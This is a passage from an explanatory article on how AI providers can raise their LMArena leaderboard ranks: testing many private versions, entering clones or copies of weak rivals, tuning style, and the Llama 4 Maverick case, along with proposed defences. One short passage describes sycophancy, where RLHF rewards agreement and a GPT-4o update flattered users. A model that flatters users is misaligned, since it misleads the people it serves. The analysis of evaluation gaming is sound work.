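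The researchers attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which released its Llama 4 models that April. They attributed 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images, which brought its total to 43. The researchers could not identify 14 other private models, and they found none from academic labs.

A model's answers about its identity are imperfect evidence of who built it. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass each prompt to another company's model, identified themselves as ChatGPT. Anyone can also download and modify Llama, and a modified copy might still identify itself as Llama. The evidence is weakest for seven models named "unicorn-engine", whose answers included an identity only 18 times in total. Without these seven, Meta's count would be 20.

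The overall finding still seems well supported. Many of the remaining models named Meta dozens of times, and Arena didn't dispute the count in its reply. Arena also confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

The count is not enough to calculate how many points Meta gained. Llama 4 came in more than one size, so the 27 versions may not all have been candidates for the same leaderboard entry. Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores, and Meta may have chosen its final version for other reasons.

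### How large the gain is

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation of up to 50 versions whose true scores averaged 1200. The main text of their paper reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, but a summary box reports about 100 points for only 10. These results can't both come from the same simulation, because by the formula above, the first implies that the versions' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second implies about 65.

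Arena objected that the original graph didn't use the Bradley–Terry model. It showed the highest of several random numbers, and the researchers had chosen how widely those numbers varied. The paper now describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, so the researchers may have revised the simulation but forgotten to update the summary box.

Arena is right that the simulation's result comes mainly from the variation it assumes between versions. If each score had a standard error of 11 points, as it would with 1,000 votes, about five-sixths of the 50-point gain would come from real differences between versions. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that private testing produces large false gains.

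Arena ran its own simulation based on real votes and found a false gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is fairly close to the 14 points in the table above. Arena calls such boosts minimal and says they shrink to zero as new votes arrive.

But 11 points is more than the top model's lead in November 2026, and enough to pass many models in the crowded middle of the table. The false gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so Arena's own estimate would rise to about 19 points at its current minimum of 1,000 votes.

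How long the false gain lasts depends on how quickly new votes arrive. In September 2025, LMArena reported more than two million votes a month. A model that received 1% of them would collect 20,000 in a month, enough to cut a 20-point false gain from 1,200 test votes to about 1 point. However, many top models have far fewer votes. If a model had 4,273, like the leader in the autumn table, and 1,200 of them came from the winning test among 27 equal versions, almost 6 points of false gain would remain.

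### The experiment on the live site

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were the same. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B. Both versions were strong candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

| Models entered | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked in between |
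|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1052 (+21/−22) | 1069 (+19/−23) | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya Vision 32B | 1059 (+18/−23) | 1097 (+29/−25) | 9 |

Arena replied that the identical copies' intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. The margins are wide enough to support this, since two identical models should finish about 12 points apart on average and at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

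This is consistent with the researchers' argument, because selective disclosure relies on ordinary noise. A provider that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points over the other copy, and readers would not have known the other copy existed. Four models ranked between the two, so the noise was large enough to change a model's rank.

Two equally good models would differ by 38 points only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one of the two 32B versions. The experiment shows that both luck and real differences can move a model several places, but it included only one pair of each kind, which is too few to estimate the usual gain reliably.

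### Uneven sampling

The study also found that some providers' models appeared in many more battles than others'. Google's and OpenAI's most frequent models each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles on their busiest days. The equivalent figures were 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small AI company.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the differences because each one is a maximum. If a model's true share of battles is 10% and the researchers sample 150 battles a day, the highest of 27 daily readings would average about 15%. Providers with more models and more days in the data will therefore tend to have higher peaks, but this effect is much too small to explain the gap between 34% and 3.3%.

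Google's peak came from an unreleased model, "enigma", which appeared in 52 of 152 sampled battles on 31 January 2025. Another unreleased Google model, "goblin", appeared in 36 battles that day. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for visitors. That could explain the high rates for leading public models. It less obviously explains the rates for models that had no public score, although Arena would have known how they were doing.

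Showing a model to voters more often reduces the false gain from each test, because more votes make its score less noisy. It also lets the provider finish its tests sooner and collect more of the visitors' prompts. Cohere received 5.9% of the prompts with one private version running and 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues argue that providers can train on this data to raise their scores further, which Arena disputes.

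"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that 61.4% of the data over the whole period went to companies' proprietary models, with about 20% going to OpenAI and 19% to Google. Arena objected to a statement that open models received only 8.8%, and gave a figure of 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models and excludes open-weight models like Llama, which anyone can download. The paper now gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

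### Models removed without notice

Arena's code listed 47 models as retired in spring 2025, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, in most cases without any announcement. They put the share of retired or inactive models at about 88% for open-weight models and 89% for fully open-source ones, compared with 80% for proprietary ones.

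Removing a model can distort the ranking if visitors' questions change over time. In one simulation, four models competed on two kinds of task, with one kind dominating the first 1,000 battles and the other dominating the next 1,000. Retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. In a second simulation, with seven models, only certain pairs could meet, and the resulting ranking put four of the models in the wrong place.

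Both simulations show the problem is possible, but they don't measure how far off Arena's actual ranking was, because the researchers chose the models' strengths and which battles took place. In one case, a model beat another 90% of the time on one task and only 20% on the other, a much larger reversal than most real models would show.

Arena accepted the complaint about notice and promised to mark retired models clearly. In its 2025 LMArena policy, it also committed to recording them in a public list from 15 June that year.

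### Whether every provider had the same chance

Singh and colleagues describe private testing of many versions as an unstated policy that favoured a few providers. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, the date on the version by LMSYS (2024). Both are partly right, because the passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted from the policy that April plainly allows anonymous tests of unreleased models but doesn't mention testing several versions and releasing one. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that providers could test multiple versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear.

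Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any provider could submit as many versions as it liked while there was capacity, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. It said, for example, that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

The example shows that Arena accepted requests from a smaller company that knew it could ask. But Cohere asked after learning about the practice from Arena, and at least some of its tests were part of the study. Finding out whether other small providers had the same chance would require a record of who asked, who was refused and who had been told they could ask, which Arena has not published.

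Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases, and said it designed this rule to stop companies from reporting the highest score they got in testing. Willison objected that this "skips over the point". The rule stops a company from advertising one version's score while releasing another, but the company can still release whichever version scored highest.

The unreleased versions' scores never appear in the public table, but their battles might affect the scores of the models that do. In August 2025, Arena said that it calculates scores using battles against models that aren't on the leaderboard, because those battles help estimate the strength of the listed ones. It gave retired models as an example and did not say whether it also uses battles against models in private testing.

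### The rules in late 2026

Arena still lets providers test multiple versions in private, "subject to our system's constraints", and its current policy sets no maximum. Each version gets its own code name and stays on the site until it has enough votes or the provider withdraws it. Arena then gives the results to the provider, which doesn't have to publish them or say how many versions it tested. Once a test of a public model begins, however, the provider can't pause or stop it.

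The main change since the study is a warning label. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to mark a score as provisional only if the provider had tested more than ten versions at once, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. The "preliminary" label it introduced that September doesn't depend on how many versions the provider tested, and Arena doesn't say how many new votes it takes to remove it.

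Careful readers can take the label as a reason to wait, but it doesn't lower the score. A company can still announce a first-place ranking on launch day, when the false gain is largest and the most people are paying attention.

A provider can also offer a model on Arena shortly before its general release and get a preliminary score immediately. The provider must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score. Arena removes the model if the released version differs. These rules prevent the provider from switching versions after the model is scored, but they don't limit how many versions it tests before choosing one.

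Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has clearly adopted only one.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Private results go only to the provider |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No published limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
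| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list of models retired from battles |

Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which copies entries from Arena's changelog, shows no change to the private testing rules between 4 November and 3 December 2026.

A limit of three versions would only partly solve the problem. Choosing the best score from three equally good versions with 1,200 votes each still produces a false gain of about 8 points, and a company could test three more after the first three finish. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts a company had made and correct for it, but companies might then test fewer experimental models.

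It seems better to base the public score only on votes cast after the provider has chosen its version. This would remove the false gain completely and still let companies use Arena to find their best model. However, each new model would either get its score after a short delay or start with a wide margin of error.

### What it costs a provider

Visitors vote for free, so a provider mainly pays to make and run the extra versions. Running them is cheap. If each version needs 1,200 votes and visitors vote in one battle out of three, it has to write 3,600 answers. At the highest price in Huang and colleagues' experiments, about a quarter of a cent per answer, running 27 versions would cost around $250. A newer model that writes longer answers might cost 5 cents per answer, for a total of about $4,900.

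The cost of making the versions varies much more. Singh and colleagues note that companies usually finish development with several candidates anyway, and testing those requires no extra training. If a company had to train 26 additional versions at an assumed $10,000 each, it would spend $260,000, slightly more than the $250,000 in extra sales in the earlier example. A large model could cost far more to retrain. Identical copies cost nothing to make, and Arena did not stop Cohere from entering two in its experiment.

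Arena may also charge for some tests. Its paid service for AI labs covers unreleased models, and Sacra reports that customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. Arena's testing policy lists no fee, so it is unclear whether a company can still test dozens of versions for free. A fee of 10 cents per vote would add $3,240 to the cost of testing 27 versions with 1,200 votes each.

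Testing many versions is much less risky than casting false votes because Arena's rules allow it. Exposure would bring some bad press but probably no penalty. Unlike someone casting false votes, the company needs Arena's cooperation. Arena decides how many versions it has room for and how often each one appears, and it could end the advantage at any time by discarding the test votes.

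## Entering copies of a model or unrelated models

Private testing lets a provider hide the versions that lose, but a provider can get a similar advantage publicly by entering the same model several times under different names. Even if every vote is honest and every score is public, the best-placed copy will tend to rank higher than a single entry would have. Arena's 2025 statement that providers could enter as many versions as it had room for covered public versions too.

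### Why an identical copy helps

Hays and colleagues study how identical or nearly identical copies of a model, which they call clones, affect a ranking when voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. This assumption favours the current method, because it leaves only random error from a limited number of votes.

A clone gets its own battles and therefore its own random error, so the provider has one more chance of a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues compare to buying another lottery ticket. The clone is also a new opponent for every other model, which shifts all the scores a little and can help or hurt the provider.

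In the simplest example, n providers each enter one equally good model, so each provider has a 1 in n chance of first place. If one provider enters k copies of its model, counting the original, its chance becomes k/(k + n − 1).

| Copies entered | Chance of first place with 10 providers | Chance of first place with 40 providers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 25% | 7.1% |
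| 5 | 36% | 11% |
| 10 | 53% | 20% |

Rivals can do the same. If all ten providers entered ten copies each, every provider would be back at 10%. The same number of votes would then cover ten times as many entries, and the margins of error would be about three times as wide. That would make entering more copies even more tempting.

Entering copies can also help a slightly weaker model outscore the leader. Suppose the leader is truly 10 points better and every score has a 95% margin of error of 10 points, the same as the leader's in Arena's autumn table. A single entry then has about an 8% chance of scoring above the leader. With five copies, the chance that at least one does so rises to about 24%.

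Hays and colleagues prove more generally that an extra copy helps a provider if the model has a real chance of coming first on a leaderboard the provider cares about, and there is also a real chance that none of the provider's models will. A copy of a model that can't win can't win either, and a provider already sure of first place doesn't need one. The leaderboard can be limited to a category, such as open-weight models or models below a certain price, so a copy can help even if the model is far from the top of the main table.

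The proof holds only with enough models and enough votes per pair. The votes keep the clone's effect on other models' scores small, although they also reduce the role of luck. The theorem doesn't specify how many models or votes are enough, so it doesn't show whether entering a copy helps on Arena today.

The advantage fades as votes come in, but more slowly than the false gain from private testing. With two copies, the higher score is on average about 6 points too high after 1,200 votes each and still about 1.4 points too high after 20,000 each. If the provider had picked one copy after a private test and collected votes only for that one, the false gain would be down to about 0.3 points by 20,000 votes. Discarding the test votes solves the problem with private testing but doesn't help here, because there was no separate test.

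Each copy costs only about $180 for 1,200 votes, at the 5 cents per answer assumed for private tests. But Arena requires a listed model to stay publicly available for at least 30 days, so the provider has to release each copy as a separate product. Customers might notice that two products behave identically, so near-copies, such as two versions saved at different points in the same training run, are safer.

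### How many places a copy gains

Hays and colleagues estimated the gain on Arena by simulating votes with and without clones of each model, adding up to five. They treated the scores from six of Arena's largest leaderboards on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, and recorded the rank of the highest-placed copy. Some models rose seven places or more with a single clone. On the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and multi-turn conversations, the models that gained most rose around eight places on average. More clones brought further gains, though each added somewhat less.

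Those three leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. Dividing the votes Arena reported for the main leaderboard on 22 November 2026 by the number of possible pairs gives about 100 per pair. The same calculation gives 34 for Arena's software and IT leaderboard, so entering copies should still help more on the specialist leaderboards.

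The best and worst models gained almost nothing from being cloned. A model that never falls below third place can rise by at most two places, and scores are further apart at both ends of the table than in the middle. Cloning therefore helps a mid-table model with close rivals more than a contender for first place.

The simulation gave every clone a full set of votes against every other model. On the real site, clones would take some of those votes from other entries, making all the scores noisier. Real votes are also spread unevenly across pairs, so a particular model could gain more or less than in the simulation.

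Arena already lists some near-copies for ordinary reasons. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B appears twice, once with its numbers stored in 16 bits and once in a compressed 8-bit form. On 22 November, the two ranked 252nd and 255th on the main text leaderboard, and 251st and 262nd on the software and IT leaderboard, which has fewer votes. Compression may have made the 8-bit version slightly worse, but chance would also tend to produce a wider gap where there are fewer votes. According to Arena's changelog, it has also listed versions of ByteDance's image generator Seedream 4 separately because they ran on another company's servers.

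Entering several different models can also give a company extra chances of a high score by luck, even if nobody intends it. Six Anthropic models held fifth to tenth place on the main text leaderboard on 22 November, with scores from 1,507 to 1,501. If all six were equally good and had margins of error of 5 points, luck alone would put the highest about 3 points above their average, and it was actually about 4 points above. Luck probably didn't gain Anthropic any places, because the nearest models from other companies scored 1,512 and 1,498.

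### Adding copies of a third model

A provider can also help its model by entering copies of a different one, which Fleisig and colleagues call strategic nomination. The provider looks for a model that loses more heavily to the provider's own model than to its rivals. Each copy adds a weak opponent against which the provider's model does especially well.

Suppose each pair of models has 100 honest votes. B beats A 55 to 45, A beats C 62 to 38, and B beats C 55 to 45. Because the pairs have equally many votes, total wins decide the order, and B leads A by 110 to 107. If someone adds a copy of C that gets the same results as the original and splits its battles with C evenly, A passes B, with 169 wins to 165.

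| Model | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 107 | 169 |
| B | 110 | 165 |
| C | 83 | 133 |
| Copy of C | not entered | 133 |

A takes first place from B, although voters still prefer B when they compare the two directly.

If voters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, strategic nomination could only work by luck, because the model that does better against C would also be the stronger one and would beat B. Strategic nomination works when people's preferences don't fit a single scale, so collecting more votes doesn't remove the problem, unlike with cloning, which relies on noise.

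Fleisig and colleagues tested the method on the same 55 models as their other attacks. For each target, they tried every model as C, added up to ten copies of it along with copies of its battles, and kept the best result. One model rose from 19th to 4th, and DBRX Instruct rose from 49th to 39th. Most gains were one to seven places, and the average was 2.7. As with false votes, models just below several others with slightly higher scores were easiest to move up.

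These gains are probably overestimated, for the same reason as the gains from strategic prompting. The dataset has about 67 votes per pair on average, so a win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Picking the best of 55 candidates therefore favours models that did badly against the target by chance.

Ten copies are also a large share of a list of 55 models. To make up the same share of Arena's 427 models, a provider would need about 78 copies, which somebody would surely notice. Fleisig and colleagues found that ten copies worked slightly better as the number of votes grew, but the researchers didn't test the copies against a larger number of other models.

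Combining nomination with strategic prompting lifted one model 45 places, though only nine models gained more than ten. The 45-place gain is larger than the two methods' largest separate gains added together. This may be partly because a language needed 20 battles to qualify for strategic prompting, and copying C's battles ten times could have pushed some very rare languages over that minimum.

### Effects of whole model families

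Adding or removing models can change the order of other models even when nobody is trying to cheat. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and recalculated the ranking of the rest. Depending on the family removed, individual models moved up or down by one to four places relative to the other remaining models.

The Claude family had the largest effect, probably because its strongest model had been in 14,000 battles, compared with 10,000 for the next most frequent model on the list. Some models ranked higher because other models from the same family were present. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, rose two places because of the other Claude models.

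Removing a family also removes many votes, which would itself change the ranking. To check for this, Fleisig and colleagues removed the same number of battles at random. Random removal explained some of the movement, but the lifts from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families were larger than it could produce. For 38% of models, adding or removing a single competitor caused a bigger rise than random removal did in five trials.

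A shift of a few places is small compared with many models' rank spreads. But it means a model's rank depends partly on which other models Arena lists, including ones no reader would consider using.

### Making providers rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a defence against clones called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each provider ranks its own models in advance. The site fits the scores as usual, then gives each model the lowest of its own fitted score and those of all the models its provider ranked above it, so no model can score higher than one its provider ranked above it.

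Suppose a provider enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1500, and by luck one scores 1510 and the other 1490. The provider has to choose which copy to list first before it knows which will score higher.

| Fitted score of the copy listed first | Fitted score of the other copy | Best score now | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1510 | 1490 | 1510 | 1510 |
| 1490 | 1510 | 1510 | 1490 |
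| Average of the two cases | | 1510 | 1500 |

The copy listed first always has the best final score, so adding a second copy doesn't raise it. The site doesn't need to identify clones, which is a strength because a provider could easily change a copy just enough to get past a similarity test.

The ICML machine-learning conference has tried a related scheme, in which authors rank their own papers. The scheme averages the scores when reviewers and authors disagree. With the clones above, averaging would give both copies 1500 in the second case, and the best score would average 1505 across the two cases. Entering a copy would still gain 5 points, so You-Rank-We-Rank takes the minimum instead.

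In the simulations, clones gained almost nothing under this system, though a few models in the middle of the rankings rose by up to two places because the clones affected other scores. The rankings also became more accurate on all six leaderboards, because providers supplied extra information about the order of their models. They stayed more accurate even when providers put some pairs of models in the wrong order, until the number of those pairs was about as large as the number of models.

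### When a provider would misreport

A provider may have a reason to list its models in a false order. Suppose it has a closed model with a true score of 1450 and an open-weight model with a true score of 1445. Neither can win the main leaderboard, but the open one could come first among open-weight models. If the provider honestly lists the closed model first and that model gets an unlucky 1435, the open model can't score above 1435. The provider can avoid this cap by listing the open model first.

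Providers could also lose rank through honest mistakes. On the software and IT leaderboard in November, Claude Fable 5.2 was outside the top fifteen, so it scored at most 1,527. Anthropic's highest entry, the older and cheaper Claude Opus 4.7, scored 1,540 and came fifth. If Anthropic had listed Fable 5.2 first, its best entry would have dropped to ninth or lower. Providers would have to predict which of their models Arena's voters prefer, and that may not be the more capable one.

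Hays and colleagues suggest lowering a score only when the two models' confidence intervals overlap, so that a provider's ranking of its own models stops mattering once the votes clearly separate them. They also suggest making the correction separately on each leaderboard. The closed model in the example isn't on the open-weight leaderboard, so it couldn't lower the open model's score there. They prove that honest ranking is then the provider's best choice with any number of votes, as long as it enters each model only once. However, two models could appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards, which might confuse readers.

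Private testing could help providers work out the right order. This would be a good use for it, as long as the site didn't count the test votes in the public ranking.

A harder problem is that providers enter models at different times. A provider could enter one copy, wait for its score, then enter another and place it above the first, repeating this until a copy scored high by chance. Requiring providers to place each new entry below their old ones would stop this, but a much better new model could then never score higher than its predecessor. A provider could also enter copies through another company, since the correction only compares models from the same provider.

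You-Rank-We-Rank wouldn't stop strategic nomination either. The provider could list its target first and the copies of C below it. The target would keep its full fitted score, and the copies would still count in the fit.

### Giving weak models less weight

Fleisig and colleagues propose a different fix, based on Nauru's voting system. A voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second gets half a point, the third gets a third of a point, and so on. Extra candidates near the bottom of a ballot therefore make little difference. Research they cite suggests that tactical voting and adding candidates are far less effective in Nauru than under Kiribati's ordinary Borda count.

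Arena's visitors don't rank all the models, so Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea. They first rank the models by win rate, then multiply the wins of the model in place r by

w = (1 − β) + β/r

With β = 0, every win counts equally, as it does now. A higher β gives more weight to wins by strong models. The last column of the table shows how closely the new ranking matched the ordinary one, where 1 means the order is identical.

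| β | Average of each model's largest gain (places) | Largest gain of any model (places) | Agreement with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

They recommend 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A value of 0.5 looks at least as good, because it is the only value that lowers both the largest and the average gain, and it changes the ordinary ranking less than 0.75 does.

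The weighting would make the scores exaggerate the leader's advantage, and they would no longer predict how often one model beats another. With β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts fully, while a win by the tenth counts about a third as much. If the two split 100 battles evenly, the fit would treat this as 50 wins to about 16. This seems a serious drawback for a defence that still allows gains of eight places.

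### What sites have adopted

Arena does not appear to have adopted either fix. Neither is listed in its changelog, which runs from July 2025 to 26 October 2026, or in the later entries that Releasebot copied up to 3 December. Fleisig and colleagues knew of no current leaderboard that protects against strategic nomination.

You-Rank-We-Rank would be easy to add to the calculation. LMArena has published the code behind all its leaderboards, and the correction only requires finding the lowest of a few scores. It would be harder to get providers to rank their models and to decide what to do when they release new ones.

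Under its current policy, Arena lists only "first-party foundation models", which should make strategic nomination more difficult. The April 2026 version lacked this condition, so anyone could have downloaded an open-weight model that suited their purpose and released it under a new name. The rule presumably excludes such copies, but a provider can still enter weak models of its own, and the policy sets no limit on how many.

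## Building a model to please the voters

A provider can enter copies of a model to get more chances with it, and can also train the model to write the kind of answer that Arena's visitors vote for. This training breaks no voting rule, because every vote is honest, but it can be hard to tell whether the answers have become better or only more popular.

### What wins votes

On average, visitors prefer longer answers. In August 2024, Arena's researchers measured how an answer's length and its use of lists, headings and bold text affected votes (LMSYS, *Does style matter?*, 2024).

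| Feature | Effect when the fit includes all four | Effect when the fit leaves out length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 points | |
| Lists | 5 points | 19 points |
| Headings | 4 points | 8 points |
| Bold text | 3 points | 10 points |

The table converts the published coefficients into points on Arena's scale. Each effect is for a difference of one unit, probably one standard deviation, between the two answers. If two models were otherwise equal, the one whose answer was a unit longer would win about 56% of the time. Formatting looks more important when the fit leaves out length, because long answers usually contain more formatting.

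Surge AI, a data vendor with an interest in the matter, complains that models can game Arena "by bolding more aggressively". These results suggest that bold text does little by itself, although 3 points can move a model several places in the middle of the table, where scores are close. Padding every answer probably helps only up to a point. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that lists and answers of a very specific length tend to do better, though he gives no data.

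Tone is harder to measure than the number of headings. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena noted that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones and introduced a similar adjustment for sentiment.

Agreeing with the user can also win votes. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course on training models with human feedback explains that this training reinforces agreement when people choose supportive, confident answers over accurate ones. Its example is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users too much. The update had looked good on the signals OpenAI used in training. Arena's votes are also quick choices between answers, so a provider that trains on them could easily end up with the same problem. Its severity would depend on how well voters judge accuracy.

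### How style control works

Style control adds the four features to the Bradley–Terry fit, so that the fit can credit part of a win to the answer's style instead of the model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The fit estimates the γs together with the models' strengths. Before rescaling, z is

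(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. A 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Suppose model A beats model B 56% of the time and its answers are typically one unit longer. The ordinary fit puts A about 42 points ahead. Style control attributes about 43 points to length, so the two models end up with almost the same score.

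The first adjusted ranking was quite different from the ordinary one. Several models start in sixth place because models could share a rank at the time.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
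| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini fell twelve places and GPT-4o mini fell five. Both are small, cheap models, which fits the complaint that style was hiding differences in ability. But the Gemini 1.5 Pro preview, a larger model, fell seven. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its tables show no change overall and a rise of one place on hard prompts.

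Style control is now the default on Arena's main text leaderboard. Arena has made at least one exception elsewhere, returning to the ordinary fit on its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. When a user called andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the published style-control data, Arena's staff added it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control for a rival human-vote leaderboard.

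### What style control cannot remove

The adjustment corrects only for the style features Arena counts. A model can still gain votes from emojis, compliments or a confident tone, as long as these don't make its answers much longer. Style control also does nothing about false votes. In Min and colleagues' simulations, cheaters still gained places on a ranking adjusted for length.

It can also remove credit a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes it longer and may also make it more correct. The fit captures only that longer answers win more often. Arena's researchers said they hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the effect of length from that of correctness. For example, a site could show some visitors a long version of an answer and others a short version with the same content.

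The adjustment is also limited because the fit uses one average effect for every kind of prompt. Suppose an extra unit of length adds 0.4 to R when people ask for stories but only 0.1 when they ask for facts, and the fit estimates 0.25 for both. A provider could make its stories a unit longer than its rivals' and its factual answers a unit shorter. The stories would gain 0.4 from voters and lose 0.25 to the adjustment, while the factual answers would lose 0.1 and get 0.25 back. The model would be 0.15 ahead on both kinds of prompt, or about 26 points.

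This might not be cheating, since good writers also fit the length of an answer to the question. But the provider would gain points from adjusting length on a score that was supposed to exclude its effect.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

The best-known case of tuning for votes is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which came out in April 2025. The version on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

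The model that developers could download was a different version, and users soon noticed. According to the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), researchers who compared the two found that the Arena version used more emojis and gave longer, more polished answers. The post calls this "benchmark cosplay".

Meta had labelled the model experimental and did not deny tuning it, describing the version as "optimized for conversationality". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experimented with many versions and was curious what developers would do with the open one. Heise called this response somewhat evasive but added that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models.

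Arena replied, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" for human preference. Arena promised to update its rules and add the downloadable version. The news site The Decoder reported that Arena also released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes.

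The downloadable version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post from 11 April that puts the model in 32nd place. AI News noted that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A drop from 2nd to 32nd is far more than luck would normally explain, so the two versions must have differed a lot in how much voters liked them. Meta has not said exactly what it changed, so it's unclear whether style made the whole difference. Meta was also testing as many as 27 private versions at the time, so some of the experimental model's score may have come from picking a version that scored well by chance.

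Arena deserves part of the blame. According to LMSYS, Arena's March 2024 policy limited the leaderboard to models that other people could use by downloading them, through an API (a connection for other software) or as a public service. If that rule still applied, the experimental Maverick should not have been listed unless Meta was offering it somewhere else. Arena listed it despite knowing the model's full name.

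Arena now removes a model if the released version differs from the one it tested, which would probably have prevented this case. But a provider can still tune a model for votes and release it as a separate product. OpenAI lists chat versions next to its other models, and Arena's changelog has separate entries for GPT-5.2 and "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". Releasing a separate version is more honest than what Meta did, because people can use the version they see in the ranking. However, a business that reads "GPT-5.2" in a headline may still buy the wrong version.

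A provider may be able to please voters without training anything. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy lets it choose a system prompt, the instructions given to a model before each chat. The provider could use a few lines to request friendly, well-formatted answers, at almost no cost. The policy requires the tested and released versions to match, but that rule doesn't mention the system prompt.

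### Training on Arena's conversations

The most direct way to learn what voters like is to study Arena's data. Arena shares conversations with the providers whose unreleased models it tests, and says it does so to help them improve those models.

Model providers have unequal access to Arena's data. Singh and colleagues point out that a provider running its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends to it, while one whose model runs on another company's servers can request only 20% of the data about its models. They estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of Arena's data, and that the leading academic and non-profit labs together received less than 1%.

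Old prompts are useful only if they resemble future ones. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) assumes that a developer can take first place on a benchmark with fixed questions by training on it. Arena's visitors write their own questions, which should make this much harder.

The prompts that Arena users write repeat quite a lot. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question chats that Arena sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing repeats reduced the collection by about 20% on average. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Arena has since tightened its filter for very common prompts, which should reduce the advantage of training on past prompts.

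The prompts also differ from what many customers need. One set of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. When Singh and colleagues wrote, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most long documents. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A provider with recent data can follow such changes sooner.

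To find out how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
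|---|---|---|
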